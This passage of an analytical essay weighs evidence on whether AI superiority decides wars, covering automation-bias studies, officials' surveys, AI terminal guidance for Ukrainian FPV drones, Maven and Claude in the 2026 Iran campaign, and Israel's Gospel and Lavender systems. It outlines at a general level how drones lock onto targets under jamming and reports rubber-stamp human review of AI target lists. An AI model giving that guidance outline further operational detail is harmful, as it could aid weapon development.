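Psychologists call these two errors algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, and automation bias, which is trusting a machine more than its record justifies. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because their automated systems failed and their crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's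 combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both excessive trust in AI and aversion to it among 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew the most fell in between.

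These participants were members of the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had gone to university. In the easier trials, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The cadets had also scored higher at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds (77% against 52%), but they were still less likely to follow bad advice after the researchers adjusted for this.

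The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of correct AI advice. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change the answer. About 44% of the cadets' 1,180 easier trials, or roughly 520, came with AI advice, and the researchers base their percentages on 516, which is nearly all of them.

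Information about testing had a clearer effect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. If officers behave the same way, that would support Kane and Chaudhry's warning that Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models could backfire.

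Senior officers are wary as well. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war against an enemy of equal strength, and rated their trust in each system. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, such as accuracy, human control and the number of civilians killed.

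On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI is a big part of the future.

Lushenko also varied which other country had adopted the system. The officers' trust was about the same whether that country was China, Russia or an American ally. This result is compatible with a fear of falling behind, because an officer can distrust a system and still want the army to buy it because China has one. Americans in general seem to reason this way about AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported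 developing such weapons, rising to 53% if another country was developing them.

Lushenko described each system to the officers as making a low, medium or high contribution to the mission, so their answers don't measure how much they expect from AI in a war.

### What officials expect, and what they would do about it

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger survey of more than 100 American national security practitioners, including retired generals and former senior officials. Their median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of the 42 who answered detailed questions about cyber security, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, but 57% thought the balance would shift towards attackers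 in the near term. Among 42 specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, 76% expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability.

Someone can hold all of these large expectations without thinking that the country with the best AI would win a war. The results announced by the Institute for Security and Technology don't show how many respondents think it would. In the foreword to the full survey, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, add their own warning, which is not a survey finding, against treating AI as a "decisive, war-winning weapon" in one area of warfare while dismissing it in another.

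The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least ten million people, and how high a risk of this respondents would accept to keep the United States in the lead. For 61% of them, the expected risk equaled or exceeded the risk they would accept. People who were sure that second place meant defeat by China should accept considerable danger to stay first, so this result indirectly suggests that many respondents aren't sure of it. They might also think defeat likely but find AI more frightening. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and nearly all the respondents had worked on AI policy in some way, so they may be more worried than other officials.

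A survey could ask about the belief directly if the question were precise. Respondents could all answer yes to "Will AI be decisive?" and mean different things. A better question would ask officers to estimate the chance that an army would defeat another of equal size and training whose AI was a year behind. An answer of 55% would mean that better AI gives a useful edge, while 95% would be close to what Trump and Hegseth seem to have in mind.

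The best evidence of how the belief affects policy comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise the president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help.

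Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They more seriously considered options that would help American companies but could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, because much of their advice depended on it.

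This fits the argument for spending, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the advice. People who already wanted to confront China may have found the idea of a first-mover advantage convincing because it supported their view. RAND could separate these explanations by telling half its groups that the advantage would last three months and the other half ten years. If the second half recommended much riskier policies, the belief would be changing their advice.

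## What the war in Ukraine shows

The war between Russia and Ukraine tests AI in a way no experiment can, because two large armies use it and keep trying to defeat each other's systems. But many claims about AI in Ukraine are really about drones, and people fly most of them.

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft loaded with explosives. Its pilot watches video from its camera and steers it into the target. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the total, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Even if the guided drones hit four times as often as the others, they would have made only about 2% of the hits.

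Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that Ukraine's army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems too high. If half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest stayed the same, total hits would rise only 2 to 2.5 times. For a twelve-fold increase, Ukraine would also need about five or six times as many drones.

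### How a drone finishes its flight alone

Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. The pilot of an attacking drone therefore loses control just before impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 120 metres in that time, so the pilot can't rely on aiming the drone at the truck before losing control.

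AI guidance takes over for those last seconds:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio as usual and finds a target with its camera.
2. Before the drone reaches the jamming, the pilot marks the target on the screen. Software on a small onboard chip locks on to that part of the picture.
3. The jammer cuts the radio link. The pilot's screen goes blank, but the chip still gets pictures from the drone's own camera.
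4. The chip finds the target again in each new picture and steers towards it, correcting for wind and for the target's movement, until the drone hits.

The Kyiv Independent compares this guidance to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. One device, the TFL-1, costs about $100 and guides a drone over its final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Others can lock on to a target from a kilometre away. The guidance also helps without jamming, because hills and buildings can block the radio signal as the drone descends.

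In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes using AI guidance to strike what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

A person still chooses the target for AI-guided drones in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that these drones can perform tasks they were trained for but can't adapt to new conditions without human help. Even in Ukraine's first attack without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the ground robots and drones remotely. The drones' software can also lock on to an inflatable tank, so developers have to keep retraining it as both armies change their decoys.

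### Where the 80% figure comes from

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, states that AI has already raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%. The 80% figure started as a forecast in a July 2024 Reuters story, which also ran in the Kyiv Post. In it, a Ukrainian official said that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50%, mainly because of jamming, and predicted that AI could raise it to about 80%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* attributes the estimate to Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator.

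In October 2024, within three months of the forecast, the trade report *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024) gave 80% as the current hit rate and attributed it to a scout drone that recognises targets. A later Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, still described the figure as a prediction.

There is also some later evidence from people who had used or built the guided drones:

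| Account | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official speaking to Reuters, July 2024 | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Prediction |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers |
| The Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | A manufacturer's preliminary results from one brigade |
| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% | Stated as fact, with no test described |

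None of these is a controlled comparison. The guidance may look better than it is if the units that get new equipment first also have the best pilots, or worse if pilots save guided drones for the most heavily jammed targets. It is also often hard to know whether a drone hit. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its guidance software by late 2024, but its chief operating officer could confirm only three destroyed tanks, along with many supply targets. Jamming had often prevented anyone from seeing the result.

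The guidance very probably helps, because it addresses the main cause of the misses. How much it helps is less certain, because that depends on the hit rate without it. Reaching 80% is a 1.6-fold gain if the unguided rate was 50%, and an eightfold gain if it was 10%. New pilots probably gain the most, and soldiers can learn to use the guided drones in a day or less, which matters to an army short of trained people.

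Greenwood cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, which found that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Those that hit armoured vehicles often failed to destroy them.

### Casualties, intelligence and planning

Kirichenko attributes 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties to drones. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites similar 2025 data from one medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV drone attacks along roads caused 70% of injuries. But that count included civilians, and a clinic near a road under constant attack may not be typical of the front.

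Drones' share of casualties can also rise without drones wounding more people. Suppose shells wound 700 soldiers a day and drones wound 300. If the army then runs so short of shells that they wound only 100, the drones' share rises from 30% to 75%. Ukraine did run short of artillery. And since most of these drones had human pilots, their share of casualties provides very little evidence about AI.

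AI may have done more for Ukrainian intelligence than for Ukrainian drones. A program called Griselda extracts useful information from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. Another, Zvook, detects threats through a network of acoustic sensors. Their findings go into shared systems such as Delta, which shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are. Bondar estimates that AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis, but that estimate doesn't measure how many battles went differently as a result.

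The known uses of AI in planning are more modest. Ukraine's long-range attacks sometimes involve about 20 drones, some of which distract or destroy air defences while the others fly on to the target. AI helps the drones spot threats and plan routes, under human supervision. AI also helped with aiming in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones close to airfields deep inside Russia and, by its own count, damaged 34% of Russia's long-range bombers. Russia continued to bomb Ukrainian cities after the raid.

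### How long an edge lasted

The jamming that AI guidance gets around was itself a response to an earlier advantage, the use of drones. According to Euromaidan Press, soldiers began adapting civilian drones for combat in 2022, and both armies introduced jamming to stop them in 2023. At first they used it only to protect their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, and drones were hitting their targets less often.

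Russia got around the jamming in 2024 with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so need no radio. By 2025 Ukraine had fibre-optic drones too, and both armies were hanging nets over their supply roads and racing to build drones that could guide themselves. In July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and soldiers had to carry supplies in on foot.

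Each new way of controlling drones gave an edge for roughly a year. The dates behind this estimate are only to the nearest year, so the edge could have lasted anywhere from a few months to almost two years. Smaller changes, such as a new radio frequency, probably give an edge for only weeks, which would fit what the American intelligence agencies wrote about measures and countermeasures in Ukraine. An army that took 33 months to adopt a new technology, as the CIA used to, could have missed the whole cycle from radio control to cable.

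A lead in AI software might last longer than a lead in hardware. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Russia can still respond by writing its own software or putting out better decoys.

An ally can also weaken a military advantage. In 2026 Ukraine used drones with satellite links to attack Russian supply lines well behind the front. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, Jack Watling expects these attacks to become less effective because of American interference with the Starshield satellite terminals that control the drones. Meanwhile, Russia is starting to reach moving vehicles behind Ukrainian lines with drones that relay signals to one another.

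### The front in late 2026

Ukraine lost about 3,600 square kilometres in 2024 (Bielieskov, 2026, *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put Russia's gains in 2026 at about 1,700 square kilometres, or 0.3% of the country, while Russia claimed 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*).

In the autumn the Russian advance more or less stopped. Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres in October, its second monthly loss in a row, according to ISW's calculation in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). For November, ISW found a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres, according to an Al Jazeera article in Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026). But the Black Bird Group, which also tracks the fighting,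 found a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometres that month, according to Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ("Ukraine's forces won back 88 km² of territory in November").

Russia has suffered heavy casualties for very little gain. Ukraine's General Staff estimated Russian casualties at 54,400 in October and a record 68,104 in November. Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that the figures don't show how many people died. Watling gives a lower rate of more than 35,000 a month, apparently for the eastern Donbas region alone. He adds that Russia is losing more soldiers than it recruits, so its force is on course to shrink for the first time since 2022.

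Ukraine's attacks have also been slow. Operation Vivaldi, north of Sloviansk, advanced 10 to 15 kilometres. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) describes how Ukrainian forces spent months cutting off supplies to the Russian drone operators and jamming crews on whom the defence depended, then sent in small groups of infantry. Soldiers who took part credit a new tactic that they won't reveal, but Meduza found nothing unusual in the published videos. Watling is more hopeful and sees some Ukrainian units getting better at combined arms attacks.

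Russia has the advantage behind the front. Its new jet-powered flying bombs cruise too high for Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones, and Watling expects Ukrainians to go without power for long periods this winter. Jomini of the West (2026) judges in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength, but Ukraine is still a long way from winning.

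It isn't possible to say how much of this is due to AI. Bielieskov gives European aid a key role in Ukraine's survival. Russian exhaustion, better Ukrainian organisation and attacks on supply lines also contributed. Drones were important to several of these factors, and some of those drones relied on AI guidance.

### Revolution or attrition?

In a 2023 essay, Stephen Biddle compared the war with earlier ones. Both armies had lost many tanks, but in 1943 Germany and the Soviet Union each lost more tanks than they had owned at the start of the year, and nobody concluded that the tank was obsolete. Biddle argued that how armies used their forces still mattered more in Ukraine than new weapons did. FPV drones had not yet become the main cause of casualties when he wrote, so his figures need updating. His conclusion has held up better, because neither army has made a deep breakthrough in the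 three years since.

Mandle (2026), in an Army War College article that seems to date from around the start of 2025, agrees that drones are not a revolution. Mandle cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10% to 15% of the armoured vehicles lost, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles have already stopped. Drones could still cause most casualties, because they are much better at killing people in the open than at destroying tanks. Mandle also notes that Russia reduced Ukraine's first-mover advantage by building its own drone force. Greenwood adds the analyst Amos Fox's argument that drones can't take ground, hold it or protect the people living there.

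People who believe AI superiority decides wars have three good replies. The simplest is that both sides have the technology, so we should expect a stalemate, as with machine guns in 1914. This explains why neither side is winning. But it also implies that a determined rival can catch up in about a year, even under sanctions, whereas a lead has to last to be decisive.

Another reply is that autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. Mandle accepts this, and expects swarms of fully autonomous drones to be revolutionary because they would be too fast for any defence that waits for human decisions. That is quite possible, but believers who argue this can't also cite the war in Ukraine as proof that AI is already decisive.

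The best-supported reply is that drones kept Ukraine's smaller army fighting. Mandle expected Russia's larger army to outlast Ukraine's and relayed predictions of a costly Russian victory, with peace talks in 2025. At the end of 2026, Ukraine is still fighting and Russia's army is shrinking. Engelsberg Ideas' *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (2026) argues that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia and that the war is turning in its favor. In The Moscow Times' *Has the Tide Turned Against Russia in the Ukraine War?* (2026), experts likewise said that Ukraine's attacks on Russian logistics were eroding Moscow's advantage.

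This advantage is very valuable to a country facing conquest, but it has not been decisive, because Ukraine hasn't been able to drive the Russians out. Most of it came from cheap drones with human pilots. A government could reasonably conclude from the war that it should buy many drones, but the war gives it much less reason to pay for the world's best AI model.

### What Ukraine can't test

The war in Ukraine can't show what happens when only one of two comparable armies has advanced AI, because both sides have similar systems and copy each other. People who expect a sudden, one-sided lead in AI to decide a war can fairly say that this one doesn't test their view.

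The AI in Ukraine's drones is very different from the frontier models that American officials hope to lead in. Ukrainian engineers often start from free, open-source software and train small models on small datasets, so that the models run on cheap chips and are easy to update. These models can follow a truck across a field but can't plan a campaign. A country could be years ahead in frontier models and still gain little advantage in this kind of drone.

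The front in Ukraine may also be unusual. Greenwood cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who argues that lessons from static lines may not apply elsewhere. A war over Taiwan, for instance, would involve ships crossing open water, with no trenches or woods to hide in.

Satellite internet has been the closest thing to a one-sided technology in this war. Ukraine, unlike Russia, could use it to steer drones far behind the front. This gave Ukraine a clear advantage in attacking Russian supply lines during 2026, but its best-known ground offensive that year advanced 15 kilometres at most.

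## What the campaigns in Gaza and Iran show

In Gaza and Iran, unlike in Ukraine, the stronger side had nearly all the advanced AI. But Israel and the United States were also far ahead in aircraft, intelligence and money, so neither war can show whether AI would decide a war between major powers. The two wars are better evidence about what happens when a rich army uses AI to choose targets on a large scale, and whether its government then achieves its war aims.

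The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the 18th Airborne Corps had been practising with.

### How Maven produces a target list

Google helped start Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes most of the steps from sensor to strike:

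1. Maven gathers data. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources for it.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video, and put a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Vision of Humanity adds that the models give each detection a confidence score.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
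4. For an accepted target, the software compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks the options.
5. An officer authorises the strike or sends it to someone more senior for approval.
6. The staff watch the result through the same sensors.

People therefore give approval twice, first when they confirm what an object is and again when they order the strike, but neither step guarantees that they check carefully.

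Language models were added later, with Palantir bringing Anthropic's Claude to classified networks from November 2024. Officers can ask such a model questions in ordinary English and use it to summarise reports or look for patterns in thousands of detections. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day, even though the Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that outsiders did not know exactly how, or how much, American forces were using these tools.

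Officers who remember working without AI tools are enthusiastic about them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the 18th Airborne Corps's work on Maven, said Maven let a staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Cooper added that humans always decide what to strike.

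### What AI added in Iran

These officers are well placed to describe the labour that Maven saves, but it is harder to tell how different the war would have been without it.

CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry find that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two comparisons must use different baselines, because the 2003 invasion also took place long before Maven. According to the American planner David Deptula, the Coalition attacked about 150 separate targets on its first day of bombing Iraq in 1991. If all these counts are comparable, which is doubtful, the pace roughly tripled between 1991 and 2003, when guided weapons were spreading but Maven did not yet exist.

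Good preparation can also achieve a lot without computers. On the morning of 5 June 1967, after Israel had studied Egyptian airfields for years, its pilots destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground. Israel and the United States had likewise studied Iran for years, and the Americans spent weeks moving forces into the region before they attacked. Many of the first day's targets were probably buildings that analysts already knew about. If so, Maven mostly helped sort them and match them to weapons, which is useful but less impressive than finding them.

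The pace also dropped after the first day. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, averaging roughly 325 a day over the last 37. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven can now handle 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, it could have processed the whole campaign's list in under three days. Something else must have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, bombs, or targets worth hitting.

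Control of the air made the strikes much cheaper. In CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, Cancian and Park compare a Tomahawk cruise missile, at $2.6 million, with an ordinary bomb fitted with a guidance kit, at $100,000. Both deliver about 1,000 pounds of explosive very precisely. Hitting 13,000 targets would cost about $34 billion with Tomahawks and $1.3 billion with the bombs, but aircraft can only get close enough to drop bombs once the enemy's air defences are gone. The coalition cleared those defences within about five days, partly because Israel had already wrecked many of them in June 2025. AI may have helped to find the rest.

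Iran's attacks weaken the case for crediting AI with the accuracy of the American ones, because Iran hit fixed targets precisely with much weaker AI. Cancian and Park found no random craters in satellite pictures of the American bases that Iran hit. Iran had decades to prepare its target lists and had agents nearby, though Russia or China may have helped with targets that moved. The coalition stopped up to 90% of the incoming missiles and drones. The rest damaged at least 228 structures, which wasn't enough to disrupt American operations much.

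The strongest evidence for AI is probably the hunt for Iran's launchers. Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80% to 90% after the first days, and many of the launchers were on trucks, which analysts have to find before they move. Some of that drop may have come from Iran saving its missiles. The coalition never stopped the attacks completely, even with command of the air, and an attack that left a nuclear power with 10% of its missiles would have failed.

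Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, told Bloomberg TV that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). The Pentagon could check such claims by publishing how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found were ones analysts hadn't already listed, and how many of those Maven had identified correctly.

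### What it cost

In early summer, when a ceasefire seemed to be holding, Cancian and Park estimated the war's cost to the Pentagon at $34 billion to $42 billion, including $26.1 billion for munitions. By late October, the Pentagon's own estimate was over $47 billion, more than 25% above its July figure (Stewart, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*, 2026). That estimate includes $29 billion to replace munitions but nothing for damage to bases (DeCamp, *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War*, 2026). Cancian and Park had put that damage at $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion, so the full cost by October was probably above $50 billion.

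Money can't replace the missiles quickly. Two weeks into the war, CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* found no immediate shortage for the fighting in Iran but warned that smaller stocks created risks in the western Pacific and Ukraine. By September, military leaders thought supplies had fallen to dangerous levels, according to The Week's *Iran* (2026).

Faster targeting can make this problem worse. Suppose an army has 3,000 long-range missiles and its factories make 600 a year. If its staff find 100 good targets a day and it fires one missile at each, the missiles last a month. If AI raises that to 500 targets a day, they last six days, and the factories still need five years to replace them. The extra speed helps if it ends the war within those six days, but otherwise the army runs out of missiles while the enemy is still fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that easier prediction increases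 demand for judgement, and in this example it also increases demand for missiles.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Klare cites a *New York Times* report, based on accounts from American officials, that an unfinished investigation had found the United States responsible.

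People disagree about why the strike happened. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

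Several of these accounts could be true at once. If a database still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have worked as designed and put it on the target list. Someone compiling targets by hand from the same records could have made the same mistake, but the list would have been shorter, and somebody might have had time to ask for a newer photograph.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each depends on the number of staff. Twenty people working around the clock could give each target almost half an hour of one person's attention, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. So the speed alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets properly. Maven's records would be better evidence than any statement from Palantir or Anthropic, because they should show how old the picture of the school was, who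 approved the strike and how long they spent on it.

Critics told Tech Brew that human oversight was becoming a rubber stamp. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a tired officer may trust language models in particular too much, because they write fluently and supply exact coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and today's models are better, but officers get less practice at catching errors when models make fewer of them.

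Whether faster targeting causes more mistakes depends on how the army uses the extra speed. If it has a fixed list of 1,000 targets and gets 1% wrong, it makes ten mistakes whether it takes a day or a month, although over a month it might learn from the first few and avoid some of the rest. If the extra speed leads it to add 4,000 less important targets, it makes 50 mistakes at the same error rate.

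### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, is the best-documented case of a target list growing this way. The Israeli army used Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that the AI system Gospel produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, and that the army attacked half of them. This would be a 730-fold increase, but the baseline is misleading because Israel could already find far more than 50 targets when it was at war. In 2014, before Gospel, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days, according to *The Guardian*.

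The number of strikes gives a more realistic comparison. The army said it hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with around 110 a day in 2014. Some of this fourfold rise must reflect the government's decision to hit much harder after 7 October.

Officers decide what counts as a military target, and the Gospel software then helps them quickly find many more buildings that qualify. Noon Post (2026) overstates the software's role when it writes that Gospel widened the definition to include "power targets", such as residential towers, universities and banks, which the army hits to put pressure on civilians. Officers had attacked towers in Gaza before.

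Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for wide use.

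If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. They weren't all attacked, and nobody has published how many were. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, as well as people who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve about 1,440 names in an eight-hour day.

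A perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths. The officers said that the army often bombed junior militants at home at night, because they were easier to find there, and that in the first weeks it accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each of them. People made that rule, and Lavender supplied enough names for the army to apply it thousands of times.

The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently under international law. "Database" is a poor description if Lavender scores people. The army also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The six officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they saw, but their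 accounts were detailed and fairly consistent, and the army has released no records to contradict them.

Not all the officers thought the software made things worse. One trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable point about judgement in war, but the same grieving soldiers were reviewing the software's choices, and they spent 20 seconds on each.

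### Fast strikes and slow politics

Israeli military sources called the 11 days of fighting in May 2021 the first AI war. In October 2023, Hamas carried out the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and Israel's leaders did not act on any warning from its sensors or software. By the time a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war, Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, and Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead. Hamas still had armed men on the streets in areas Israeli troops had left. Most of the hostages who came home alive were released under ceasefire deals.

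Trump expected the war with Iran to last four to five weeks, as Price reported in *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026). The main bombing campaign ended in a ceasefire on 8 April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

On 2 March, Trump had listed four objectives, which Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) reprints. This is roughly how they stood in early December:

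| Objective | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles and its ability to make more | Partly met. Iran lost many launchers and factories but can rebuild |
| Annihilate its navy | Mostly met. The US military claims to have sunk over 90% of it |
| Make sure Iran never gets a nuclear weapon | Unknown. Inspectors can't get into the bombed sites |
| Stop it arming and directing forces abroad | Not met. Hezbollah and the Houthis are still fighting |

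The entries on missiles and the navy rely on CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?*, which was written during the bombing and judged that the damage was real but fell short of the more ambitious American goals. UN inspectors don't know where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Neither more bombing nor faster target selection can solve that problem unless someone finds the plant.

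Bringing down the government was another main goal. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other leaders. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* reported that the government was taking an even harder line in August.

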